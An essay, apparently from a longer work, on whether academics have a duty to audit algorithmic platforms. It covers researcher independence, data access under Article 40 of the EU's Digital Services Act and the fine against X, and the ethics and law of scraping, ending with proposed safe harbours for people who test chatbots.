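Academics can also gain from finding harm. An audit that exposes a famous company may bring publication in a leading journal, press coverage and invitations to advise governments, while finding no harm brings very little. If 20 teams test a harmless service at the 0.05 level, about one will find a harm by chance, and if only that team publishes, the public will hear of a fault that doesn't exist. In Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024), David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research, says it is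 "very, very rare" for people who come to YouTube for baking videos to end up at Nazi websites. He and his co-authors, most of them at universities, argue that people overestimate how much false and inflammatory material the average person sees. Rothschild's employer has an interest in this question, but so does an academic who has built a career on the dangers of misinformation.

No one has a good measure of how much the career value of finding harm biases research. The bias may be smaller than the bias from company funding, because no single organisation directs it and rival academics gain from exposing a false alarm. But it is still a reason to apply the same tests to critics as to companies. Both should publish their methods in advance, report findings of no harm, and let others repeat the work.

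### Which parts the duty needs

No researcher is free of all these dependencies, so a duty that required complete independence would apply to no one. To look for harm and report it, researchers need some kinds of independence much more than others.

Independence depends most of all on freedom to publish. An operator with a veto could block the findings that the public most needs. A long delay may do nearly as much damage, since the software may have changed by the time the report appears. The database researcher could reasonably give the company 30 days to check her paper for applicants' names, but she should not sign a contract that lets the company object to her conclusions.

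The choice of question matters almost as much, but more for the field than for each project. One team can study what Meta allows with little harm, provided that other teams can study what Meta would rather they didn't. If all researchers wait for companies to invite them, the field will miss some harms, even if every researcher is honest.

Researchers need some way to check the data, even if they don't own it. The 2020 team has deposited data with personal details removed, and outside academics can apply to use it to test the team's calculations. They can't use it to find out whether Meta left something out at the start. Donated feeds or an audit with artificial accounts could provide a partial check, because that data doesn't come through the company.

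Funding from an operator is the easiest kind of dependence to see, but it may not be the most serious. An unconditional, openly declared grant seems less dangerous than unpaid work with data that the operator controls. Operator funding becomes a problem when a few companies support most of a field's leading researchers, or when readers can't find out who has taken it. Researchers who request data under the DSA have to declare their funding and conflicts of interest, and journals could check such declarations.

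Nobody can remove the prospect of a future job in industry, but a university can make it matter less by giving secure posts to researchers who audit companies. It can also avoid leaving a project entirely to junior researchers who expect to look for such jobs.

The claim that academics are independent observers is therefore too broad. It is true of some academics on some projects, and universities, funders and journals can make it true of more. But these institutions can't stop an operator from withdrawing access to its records, and researchers who are supposed to monitor a system for years can't depend on a company's continued goodwill.

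## Whether a duty to monitor brings a right to data

A researcher can refuse a company's money and insist on the last word over her paper, but that doesn't get her the records that only the company holds. If academics have a duty to monitor algorithmic systems, it may seem obvious that they also have a right to those records:

1. Researchers ought to monitor algorithmic systems for serious harm.
2. They often can't do so without the operator's data.
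3. So operators must give researchers the data.

The conclusion doesn't follow. A common principle in ethics is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do what they can't. On that principle, the second statement limits the first. A researcher who can't get the log that would explain Ana's feed has an excuse for not explaining it, but that doesn't oblige the company to provide the log. Similarly, promising to drive a friend to hospital doesn't give someone a right to a neighbour's car.

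The excuse is also narrow. It doesn't cover work that needs no company data, such as sending matched résumés to hiring software, or a researcher who could have got the data by applying but never did. A duty to monitor presumably includes some duty to seek data where the law offers a way to get it, if the burden is reasonable.

Researchers who want more than an excuse need a *claim right*, which exists only if someone else has a duty to provide what they claim. Showing that the company has this duty requires a further premise about the company.

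### Why a company might owe outsiders its records

One possible premise is that the company creates the risk. If the neighbour had knocked the friend down, he would owe him the use of his car and much more. A company that ranks posts for 15-year-olds exposes them to a risk, makes money by doing so, and is the only one with the evidence of how large the risk is. It seems fair to make the company account for that risk to the people it exposes.

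Even if a company owes the public an account of its service, it could give that account to a regulator or to its users. The case for giving academics access also requires that the company's own account isn't credible and that the regulator has too few people to investigate every question worth asking. Even then, the researcher would be acting on the public's behalf. This argument would justify giving her records to find out whether the service harms teenagers, but not to write a paper on how slang spreads.

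Another possible premise is that the public interest outweighs the company's interest in secrecy. This covers more cases, because the company need not have done anything wrong. A blameless neighbour may still have to lend the car if the friend will otherwise die. But the argument has to be made separately for each set of records, by weighing how serious the suspected harm is, how much the records would reveal about it, and what harm or burden disclosure would cause. Neither the researcher nor the company is impartial about these questions, so this premise also favours having a regulator decide.

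European officials offer a third justification for access. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes the EU's access rules as enshrining academic freedom, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. That seems a weaker basis, because academic freedom mostly protects scholars from interference. It lets a historian write about a family, but it doesn't entitle her to the family's private letters. It would also protect research on any subject equally, whether slang or harm.

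### Privacy, secrecy and the case of Cambridge Analytica

Privacy is the most serious objection to a right of access. Ana and the people who wrote to her have their own claims over the log of her feed, so the company alone can't decide to give it away. The company's responsibility for a risk doesn't cancel those claims.

The Cambridge Analytica affair is a difficult case for anyone who wants academics to have this data. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality quiz, which about 270,000 people installed. Facebook then let outside applications collect data on users' friends as well, so Facebook later estimated that the quiz may have reached the records of up to 87 million people. Kogan's private company passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Newspapers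 exposed the affair in March 2018.

The episode shows that data isn't safe just because a university researcher holds it. Almost none of the people whose records Kogan collected had agreed to it, and those who took the quiz had not agreed to help a political consultancy. The episode also complicates Lazer's complaint about Facebook's 2015 cut in outside access, because the cut ended the kind of access Kogan's quiz had used.

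However, no regulator had examined Kogan's purpose, commercial ties or security, and Facebook offered the same access to developers of games and other applications. The case is therefore a strong argument against access without checks, but a much weaker one when checks are in place. A declaration of independence would be a weak check, because someone willing to mislead users would probably also sign a false one. A *secure processing environment*, a closed computer system in which researchers can analyse records but can't take them away, gives better protection because it relies less on anyone's honesty.

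Companies also object that disclosure would give rivals trade secrets, such as how a successful feed ranks posts, or weaken security by showing spammers how a service catches them. These concerns are legitimate, but closed systems and confidentiality agreements can largely meet them, as Casper and colleagues argue for AI models. The objections are reasons to control how a researcher sees the records and what technical detail she publishes.

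Some companies also weaken their case against sharing data with researchers by selling it. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. According to Weller, platforms resisted the EU's rules by arguing that researchers would be careless with sensitive data, although the platforms regularly sold the same data to customers.

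### How Article 40 works

Article 40 of the *Digital Services Act* (DSA), the EU's law on online services, turns this moral argument into a legal obligation. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission has designated them. The Commission had made 28 designations by August 2026, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

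The law reflects the premise about creating risk. As Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, summarises it, the special duties of these services begin with identifying and assessing any *systemic risk* that comes from their design or use. They must then reduce those risks and, among other things, give researchers data to study them. There are two routes, which the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) sets out:

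| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Non-public data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Example** | Posts that anyone can see | What individual users saw |
| **Available since** | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |
| **Who may ask** | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers at a research organisation |
| **Whom they ask** | The platform | A national regulator |
| **Time limit** | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days for the regulator's decision |

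On both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and be able to protect the data. They may request only necessary and proportionate data, and only for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. Those who want non-public data must also commit to publishing their results free of charge. A person who meets all the conditions becomes a *vetted researcher*.

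The systemic risks include illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to elections, public security, public health, minors or people's mental well-being. They also include harm to fundamental rights such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination. Almost everything that outside auditors of platforms have studied would fit on this list.

The DSA gives researchers access to data only for studying risks in the EU, but the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* explains that researchers anywhere in the world can in principle get access if they meet the other conditions. A team in Delhi could therefore apply, but not for a study only about Hindi speakers in India. As a result, the DSA will do little to correct the neglect of languages that matter less in Europe.

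The procedure for non-public data is much the longer of the two. Take a researcher in Kraków who wants to know whether a video service with its European headquarters in Dublin pushes dieting posts at teenagers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, she would proceed roughly as follows:

1. She checks whether public data would be enough, which the Irish regulator expects of applicants, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. It wouldn't be, because public pages don't show what any 15-year-old saw.
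2. She applies through an EU portal to either the Polish or the Irish regulator. She has to prove her affiliation, declare her independence, list her funders and the amounts, justify the data she wants, and explain how she will keep it secure. Since the records concern individuals, she also has to give a legal basis for using them and show that she has assessed the risks to their privacy.
3. If she applied in Poland, the Polish regulator sends the file to Ireland with an initial assessment. The Irish regulator makes the decision, because the service is established there.
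4. Within 80 working days, the Irish regulator either sends the service a "reasoned request" for the data or tells her why it won't. It can take longer if it gives reasons.
5. The service can ask for changes to the request, for example because the data doesn't exist. It can also propose mediation, but the outcome doesn't bind the regulator.
6. The service provides the data in the way the regulator has specified, either by sending it to her or by letting her work in a secure processing environment.

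The Commission's rules give companies little room to rely on trade secrets. Commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access, though they can justify a more secure form of it. Companies can also resist by appealing. A service that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all may have to appeal quickly, and in Ireland, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, by the law firm Matheson.

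The regulation's examples of data researchers can request cover most of what only operators hold. They include records of what individual users saw and did, the data used to personalise recommendations, advertising prices, and the results of *A/B tests*, in which a company tries a change on some users and compares them with others. With the first two, the researcher in Kraków could largely determine whether teenagers' own choices or the ranking had filled their feeds with dieting posts. Services should also supply changelogs, which would have helped outsiders interpret the 2020 election study.

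A researcher still has to know what data to ask for. The regulation says services should publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called the existing ones "underdeveloped and highly superficial". Applicants may ask for data that isn't in a catalogue, but only if they can guess that it exists. The academics who worked with Meta in 2020 had the same difficulty, even though they could ask Meta's staff.

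Independence may also be hard to check. The regulation gives a signed declaration as an example of how applicants can demonstrate it. Journals rely on declarations too, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that these often leave out ties to companies. But regulators ask for more than most journals do, including who is paying for the project, how much and for how long.

### Public data and the fine against X

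The route for public data has a longer record, and the best evidence about it concerns X. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, its first decision of this kind. The fine included €40 million for obstacles to researchers, and the rest was for a misleading blue checkmark and an inadequate database of advertisements.

Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the decision in January 2026 as evidence of European censorship. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, found in it a detailed account of how X had treated researchers, based partly on the Commission's exchanges with more than 20 researchers and other experts. The Commission objected to four things:

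- **Eligibility.** X turned away researchers who were outside the EU or had no institution behind them, and it read "systemic risk" very narrowly.
- **Review.** For the first five months after the obligation took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. Later it sometimes took more than a month to reply, while it demanded replies from applicants within two weeks. Three part-time employees handled the requests.
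- **Limits on use.** The researchers whom X accepted got too little data. X also limited how long they could use it, but the Commission did not find that limit unlawful.
- **Independent collection.** X's terms of service forbade researchers to collect public data themselves, for example by scraping.

X accepted 4.7% of applications for data access in May 2024. The figure covers one month at one company, and it is public only because whoever redacted most of the other acceptance figures missed it. Some of the rejected applications may have been poor. But X refuses people for living outside the EU, even though the law allows them to apply, so it is certainly rejecting some good applications.

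X's privacy argument for keeping non-Europeans out was weak, because X sold anyone the same level of access it offered researchers for $5,000 a month. A year of that access costs $60,000, more than twice what Piccardi and colleagues paid all the participants in their experiment on X's feed. The Commission held that charging researchers without offering an alternative unlawfully restricts their access.

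The Commission also rejected X's narrow reading of systemic risk. Marsh and Seiling give the example of an American who wants to collect posts about elections in many countries, some of them in the EU. X would have objected that the study wasn't exclusively about Europe, and that it looked at what people did on X instead of how X's systems worked. The Commission considers that such a study still contributes to understanding risks in the EU, and that researchers may use large or small samples and explore without a fixed hypothesis. This matters for monitoring because someone looking for an unknown harm can't say in advance which posts will be relevant.

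Researchers do not yet have what they asked for, despite the fine. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted a plan under which X will screen applications faster, charge nothing, and stop forbidding eligible researchers from scraping public data. According to *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to carry out the plan, followed by an external audit. The board of national regulators had found the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to have its changes audited. A researcher whom X wrongly turned away in 2023 will have waited more than three years by the time X has to comply in full.

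The courts may also narrow the obligation. X, Elon Musk and X.AI Holdings, a related company that the Commission held liable with them, each brought an action on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) lists X.AI Holdings' eight arguments in Case T-120/26. In the first three, the company denies that it is liable for what X does. It alleges an unfair procedure in the fourth, disputes the findings on the checkmark and the advertising database in the fifth and sixth, and challenges the fine in the eighth.

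The seventh argument, the only one that concerns researchers, is that the Commission read Article 40(12) too broadly and imposed obligations about the extent and manner of access that the article doesn't contain. If the judges accept only the first three arguments, X.AI Holdings will escape the fine and researchers will lose nothing. A ruling that accepts the seventh could let every large platform give researchers less access than the Commission now demands.

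The American government has sided with X, asking on 24 September 2026 to join the cases brought by X and Musk. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) accuses the Commission of overreaching its jurisdiction and objects to holding Musk personally liable as X's owner. The EU replied the next day that it was "ready to defend" the fine, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026).

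The Commission has also questioned how companies other than X treat researchers. AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, made binding commitments in June 2025 that cover access to public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also failing to give researchers adequate access, an accusation the companies can still answer. When the Commission listed its enforcement of researcher access in May 2026, the results were AliExpress's commitments and the fine against X, with no final decision on Meta or TikTok.

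### The first requests for non-public data

The newer route matters more for monitoring because it covers the records that outsiders can't get through scraping or artificial accounts. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the route opened. Most concerned social media and covered subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. In mid-September, Weller said that regulators had not yet approved any applications.

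Eighty working days from 19 May is about 10 September, allowing for Irish public holidays. The normal time limit had therefore run out even for the latest of the 49 by the time Weller spoke, though regulators can extend it. She said regulators went through several rounds with applicants before considering approval. The lack of approvals may partly reflect caution with the first cases, which set the pattern for later ones. Even so, nobody had used the scheme in its first ten months to examine a platform's internal records.

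In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe one refusal in some detail. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, applied for data on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study whether paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had unfairly amplified candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Commission had opened its own investigation into TikTok and election risks, so the subject plainly qualified. The team asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool failed to deliver, and for non-public data such as content that users had reported and the company's internal moderation guidelines.

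The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria. According to the regulator, the team had not:

1. proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers;
2. said enough about their independence from commercial interests;
3. shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements;
4. justified the data and the periods they asked for;
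5. explained which results they would publish, given the need to protect personal data.

The first failure concerned proof of employment. The researchers had full-time university jobs, but they sent their proof in a language that is not an official language of the Irish regulator. They had assumed that Dutch law would govern an application made in the Netherlands, but the Dutch regulator only gives an opinion, and the binding decision is made under Irish law.

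Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for the rejection. They had written the application like a grant proposal, for other academics, when it was a legal request that a company might challenge in court. They had also applied before much of the guidance existed. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the Irish regulator's guide for applicants on 20 February, the day after the rejection. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

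One early rejection can't show that the standard is too high, especially since the application had avoidable faults. But the team included a lawyer, and two of its members had taken part in a European Research Council trial of the procedure. A computer scientist at a small university without specialist legal staff would probably do worse, so the standard, like unpaid collaboration, favours rich institutions.

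Applying for data also adds to the burden of monitoring, and the case for a duty depends on that burden being acceptable. An application takes months and may yield no data, and a study that compares several platforms needs a separate application for each. Goanta and Iamnitchi note that some of this data may be too sensitive to share with a journal's reviewers or with other teams who want to repeat the analysis. Academics would then do more work for results that count less towards their careers and that the public has less reason to trust.

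Even so, they don't ask to remove the safeguards. They write that they might contest the burden of proof as researchers, but as citizens they would be disappointed if such data came without strict conditions. Strict conditions seem right for records of what individual teenagers watched, but less obviously so for data that identifies nobody, such as TikTok's moderation guidelines or monthly counts of the videos it recommends to minors. A faster procedure for this kind of data would save both sides work without repeating the mistake that let Kogan collect the records of millions of people.

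### Who can enforce the right

If a platform refuses to give a researcher public data, she can complain to a national regulator or to the Commission. But the Commission says it will not give an opinion on individual cases. It looks for signs that a company is breaking the rules systematically and may then act. Peers notes that the courts have not settled whether a researcher could sue a platform herself for breaking the DSA.

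Researchers currently have less than a full claim right under Article 40(12). The platform has a legal duty that benefits them, but enforcement is mainly up to officials. This fits the idea that the platform owes an account to the public and that researchers act on the public's behalf, but it works poorly for anyone who needs the data this year. Applicants for non-public data are better placed in one respect, because the regulator must answer each of them and give reasons.

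### Britain and the United States

British law is at an earlier stage. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to make regulations requiring online services to supply information for independent research into online safety, but researchers gain no access under this power until ministers use it. The expert taskforce that reported in September 2026 set out steps towards a secure British system of access, and Gardener describes its report as a contribution to an ongoing policy debate.

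*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) points to a further use for the data, which is to check whether protections for teenagers work. Meta agreed in 2026, subject to a court's approval, to protect American teenagers with default time limits and restrictions on late-night use, and the British government expects similar measures for users in Britain. A government that demands such measures has its own reason to open the records, since otherwise it will have to rely on the company's account of the results.

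The United States has no general law that gives researchers access to platform data. Senators from both parties introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023, but it remains a proposal. Under the bill, the National Science Foundation would review proposed studies, and platforms would have to supply data for those it approved. This resembles the European route for non-public data, except that a research funder would take the regulator's place. A funder has experience judging the quality of studies, but it would need help with privacy and with companies that refuse to comply. In the meantime, American researchers can apply under the DSA if their work bears on risks in Europe.

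### ChatGPT, and the systems the law leaves out

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large platforms. Weller found it odd to call a chatbot a search engine, but ChatGPT now includes search functions, and the DSA has no separate category for large AI services. The DSA's special obligations begin four months after designation, so researchers should be able to request ChatGPT's data under Article 40 from December 2026.

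Access to public data will probably give researchers little, because conversations with a chatbot are private, while most posts on X are visible to anyone. Non-public data could be far more useful. Researchers might ask how often ChatGPT answers questions about voting, which sources it uses, how its answers changed after an update, or what the company's own tests found about emotional dependency. The conversations themselves would be among the most sensitive records anyone has requested under the DSA, so researchers can realistically expect either totals or access within a closed system.

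Researchers' access to chatbot data will depend largely on whether regulators treat the whole chatbot as the designated service or only its search function. The Commission's examples of data that researchers can request do not include a model's internals, which Casper and colleagues consider necessary for a rigorous audit. These rules do not cover chatbots with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

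The legal right to data under Article 40 depends on the size of a service's audience, so it leaves out most of the systems that people can neither avoid nor inspect. A researcher can't use it to get data from a company whose software ranks job applicants, because employers buy that software and the public doesn't visit it. Article 40 also doesn't cover the risk scores that courts use or the formulas that allocate home care. The moral argument from created risk is at least as strong for these systems as for a video service, since an applicant can't switch to a different ranking.

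## Which methods are permissible without the company's consent

The database researcher has no legal right to records of how the hiring software treats applicants, and the company hasn't given her any, but she could test the software without the company's consent. Suppose a job site uses it to rank candidates for employers. She could invent 400 candidates who differ only in age, open an employer account, and run a program that records the order in which the site lists them. This would be an *adversarial audit*, an audit that the system's operator neither commissioned nor agreed to. It would probably break the site's *terms of service*, the rules users accept when they join.

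The case for monitoring assumes that academics can do this work without unacceptable consequences for themselves, the users they study or their other research. Scraping and artificial accounts often break a website's terms. If breaking those terms is seriously wrong, or exposes researchers to lawsuits they can't afford, that assumption is false for much of the work.

### What websites forbid

*No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers* (Fiesler, Beard and Keegan, 2020) examined the terms of 116 social media sites as of November 2017. Of these, 63 banned automated collection, 47 banned data collection but did not specify a method, 24 required permission, and 14 banned even copying by hand. Some sites had more than one of these rules. Two made exceptions for search engines and public archives, but none made one for academic research. FetLife, a social network for people with unusual sexual interests,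 specifically banned research without its written consent.

Most of these bans apply both to a rival that copies a site's customer list and to a scholar who tests the site for discrimination. Companies have little reason to be more precise, since a broad ban has no downside for them and a narrow one takes work to write. Some companies tell researchers privately that they don't mind the research. In at least one case, a large platform agreed to a researcher's request, then refused on its lawyers' advice to confirm this for a journal. A ban is therefore weak evidence that a company objects to a particular study, and even weaker evidence that it has a good reason to object.

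Fiesler and her co-authors conclude that terms of service should not be the only basis for deciding whether collecting data is ethical. A researcher who relies only on the terms assumes that breaking them is always wrong and that nothing else about data collection can be unethical.

### The company's property and the researcher's promise

Companies tend to think of their sites as private property. Christian Sandvig, a professor at the University of Michigan who studies discrimination by algorithms, recalls a company comparing scraping to walking into a shop and digging a hole in the middle of it "for scientific purposes".

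The comparison exaggerates the damage, because a hole gets in the way of other customers and a program that requests pages slowly does not. Scraping is more like writing down a shop's prices. The shopkeeper may ask the visitor to leave, and a visitor who comes back in disguise is being somewhat dishonest. But few people would think this seriously wrong if she wanted to find out whether the shop charges some customers more than others. The property argument is much stronger against scraping that slows or crashes a site. But companies must worry about more than that, since 14 of the sites also banned copying by hand, which hardly burdens a server.

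A second argument is that the researcher made a kind of promise by clicking "I agree". The usual reply is that nobody can negotiate these terms and hardly anyone reads them. The terms in the 2020 study averaged 5,520 words, which take about 22 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. These facts excuse an ordinary user better than a researcher who knows what the terms forbid and has planned her audit around them.

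Her better reply is that a promise is much less binding when keeping it would hide serious harm to other people. Fiesler and colleagues imagine a site that allows research only if the findings favour the site. A court might enforce that condition, but it is hard to see why anyone would be morally bound by it. According to Communications of the ACM, computing's main professional code also allows "compelling ethical justifications" for breaking a law that has an inadequate moral basis or causes recognisable harm, and a website's terms have less authority than a law.

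Still, a promise to follow the terms of service has some moral weight. Zimmer, Fiesler and Vitak (2026), in *Research Ethics*, recall that ethics classes use the example of someone who steals to feed the poor to distinguish law from morality. We excuse that theft more readily if people are hungry, there is no honest way to get the food, and the owner can easily spare it. Similar conditions seem right for breaking terms of service. The suspected harm should be serious, no permitted method should be able to answer the question, and the breach should do little damage. The audit of the job site would probably meet all three conditions, but a study of which adjectives people use in their profiles would fail the first.

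### The public interest

In a 2021 keynote lecture, Sandvig argued for a general "right to audit" computer systems in the public interest. He based his case partly on older studies of discrimination. In one from the early 1970s, pairs of observers posed as couples with the same background and visited 25 American apartment houses that had advertised vacancies. Landlords told 80% of the white pairs that apartments were available, but told fewer than half of the ethnic minority pairs the same.

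Those landlords had not consented, and the observers lied to them and wasted their time. Social scientists and courts have generally accepted such studies anyway, because there is often no other way to document discrimination. Sandvig argues that an audit of a large platform is easier to justify, because the company will probably never notice the burden, while a fault in the platform may affect millions of people.

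This argument is persuasive about the company's interests, but it treats researchers as if they simply represented the public. Researchers also get publications, promotions and sometimes fame from their data, and those with access to unusual data may even prefer that others don't get it. A researcher who stands to gain from an audit is therefore not the best judge of whether the public interest justifies it, and should have to persuade someone with nothing to gain.

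### The people in the data

A company's consent is separate from its users' consent. A ban on scraping protects the company's control of the data but doesn't necessarily protect the people who supplied it. In 2010 PatientsLikeMe, a health support site, caught a marketing firm's program copying its members' posts and ordered the firm to stop. Members were alarmed to realise that the site was defending its ownership of their posts rather than their privacy. It was already selling their data to researchers under terms that members had accepted but many hadn't understood.

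A project can follow a platform's terms and still be harmful. The Samaritans Radar tool, for example, let people monitor their friends' tweets for signs of suicidal thoughts without the friends' consent. It complied with Twitter's rules but closed after a public outcry over its flaws and the ways people could misuse it.

Most American ethics boards treat public posts like behaviour in a public place, which researchers may observe without asking. In a survey that Fiesler and her co-authors cite, only a third of the board members who responded thought boards should review studies that scrape websites, and 5% thought such studies should require consent beforehand. Twitter users, however, mostly did not know that researchers used their tweets. Whether they minded depended on what the tweets were about, who was studying them and why.

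Researchers often can't ask everyone in their data for consent. Brown, Gruen and colleagues (2024), in *Web Scraping for Research*, point out that data on social ties always includes people other than the one who agreed. Even if Ana, the 15-year-old who donated her feed, and her parents agree to a study, her friends haven't. But a researcher who wants to know how many dieting posts Ana saw doesn't need to know who wrote them. A program on Ana's computer could count the posts by subject and send only the totals. Her friends still wouldn't have a choice, but this would remove most of their reason to object.

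The privacy argument is therefore more a reason to limit what researchers collect and keep than a reason to forbid collection. It is strongest where people have shared something sensitive with a limited group. FetLife's ban on research probably deserves more respect than a ban on copying job advertisements, because many FetLife members could suffer if outsiders identified them.

### Whether breaking the terms is a crime

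The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access. Prosecutors have sometimes argued that this covers anyone who breaks a website's terms. In 2012 a judge mocked the idea that people could go to prison for falsely calling themselves "tall dark and handsome".

In 2016 Sandvig and other researchers challenged the Act in a federal court in Washington. The case concerned creating fictitious accounts on job sites to test for discrimination, which is almost exactly what the database researcher has in mind. In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, the court held that breaking a site's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. As Brown and colleagues explain, this applies to a researcher who doesn't break through technical controls. The court did not decide whether the Constitution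 protects such research.

A trial court made that decision, so other courts don't have to follow it. But in 2021 the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly, in *Van Buren v. United States*. It ruled that a police officer had not broken the Act by looking up a licence plate for money, because he was entitled to use the database. The risk of prosecution for an ordinary audit in the United States therefore seems low. Fiesler and her co-authors wrote in 2020 that the government had never used the Act against anyone for breaking terms of service in the course of research or journalism.

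The Act also lets companies sue. In 2016 Facebook won a case against Power Ventures, a firm that had been accessing Facebook data through the accounts of users who agreed to it. The court found that the firm violated the Act only when it carried on after Facebook had sent a letter telling it to stop and blocked its computers. A researcher who gets such a letter is in a much weaker legal position afterwards, even if her methods haven't changed.

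### When a company objects

A company can also sue for breach of contract, but it has to show a valid agreement, a breach, and resulting damage. Researchers who never logged in may be able to dispute that there was a valid agreement. In 2024 a Californian court held that Meta's terms did not stop a data firm, Bright Data, from scraping pages that anyone could see without an account. The database researcher couldn't use this defence, because she would have to open accounts and accept the terms.

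Facebook's dispute with New York University never reached a court. The university's Ad Observatory studied political advertising with a browser extension that thousands of volunteers installed. The extension sent the researchers copies of the ads Facebook showed the volunteers, along with information about how advertisers had targeted them. Facebook's public database left out much of the targeting information. In October 2020 Facebook told the researchers to stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its official research tools.

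Facebook said it was protecting privacy, as its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission after Cambridge Analytica required. The commission's consumer protection chief replied publicly that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The privacy argument was also weak because the volunteers had consented and the other people whose names the extension collected were mainly advertisers. Facebook could still enforce its terms by disabling accounts, without defending its argument in court. Because it never sued, no judge has ruled on the dispute.

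In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate. CCDH had used scraped posts in reports that criticised X for allowing hate and misinformation. The lawsuit accused CCDH of breach of contract and of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, among other things, according to Nayar, who helped write the Electronic Frontier Foundation's account of the case. The foundation supports CCDH.

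A federal judge dismissed X Corp's lawsuit against nonprofit researchers in March 2024. Brown and colleagues report that the court saw no harm to X from the scraping, because the posts were already public. X had lost money because advertisers left after reading the reports. In *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp's Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*, the Knight First Amendment Institute says that it and other civil liberties groups had argued to the court that companies shouldn't be able to use contract claims to recover for damage to their reputation from criticism.

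X appealed, and at the hearing in 2026 one judge questioned its claim for damages and another doubted that the nonprofits it had sued could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled yet. If it adopts those judges' views, companies will find it hard to win such cases against researchers who copy public posts and report them accurately. But CCDH was still defending itself more than two years after it won in the trial court in 2024, and few researchers could afford such a long legal defense.

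### Who can afford the risk

A tenured professor can usually expect some help from the university's lawyers, but a doctoral student may not be able to count on it and may need the next contract to stay in the country. University lawyers work for the university, and Brown and colleagues suggest that researchers who face serious legal risk may want their own lawyer. When researchers ask for approval to scrape a site, the university's lawyers often say no and the ethics board usually says that legal risk is outside its remit, so many go ahead without formal backing and hope that nobody sues.

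Companies also grant permission unequally. Before Twitter ended free access for academics, it approved some applications and refused nearly identical ones without giving reasons, and applicants couldn't appeal. Social Science One, Facebook's data-sharing programme, chose 13 lead researchers in its first round, two of whom appear to have been women. Outsiders don't know how many women applied, so they can't tell whether the selection was biased.

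If the researchers with the most protection do most of the auditing, they will tend to study what they know. Platform audits do concentrate on English, and apart from TikTok, Baidu and Yandex, researchers have audited hardly any platforms founded outside the United States. Audits of Baidu and Yandex could be particularly valuable because these companies work with the Chinese and Russian governments to censor political content, but a researcher living in either country would risk much worse than a lawsuit.

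The same algorithm can have different effects in different languages, because it has different material to choose from and the company moderates some languages more carefully. Scherr and colleagues found large differences between countries and languages in how often Google showed a suicide helpline to people who searched for suicide-related terms. In some countries it seemed never to show one. An audit in English alone would have missed these differences.

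If the duty to take part in adversarial audits applies only when the burden on the researcher is acceptable, it cannot bind all researchers equally. A tenured citizen at a rich university has a fairly strong duty, while a doctoral student on a temporary visa has almost none. That seems fair to the student but less fair to the speakers of neglected languages, since the people best able to notice what is going wrong are often excused from looking.

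Universities can protect researchers from the cost of lawsuits by sharing the risk. Suppose an audit has a 1% chance of leading to a lawsuit that costs $500,000 to defend. A researcher acting alone would risk financial ruin. A group of universities that backed 100 such audits should expect about one lawsuit, and could cover it with $5,000 from each project. If they also protected partners in other countries, more people could do audits without taking that personal risk. The institutions have a duty to arrange this protection.

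### Safe harbours for testing AI

People who test chatbots have an additional problem. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, a tester has to ask it to, and the company may suspend her account because she looks like a criminal. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers a *safe harbour*, a promise of protection for work done in good faith, in two parts:

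- Under the legal part, companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, such as reporting dangerous faults before publishing them and respecting users' privacy.
- Under the technical part, companies would promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Since companies might favour friendly researchers, the proposal suggested that universities or other independent bodies help decide who qualifies, and that researchers be able to appeal.

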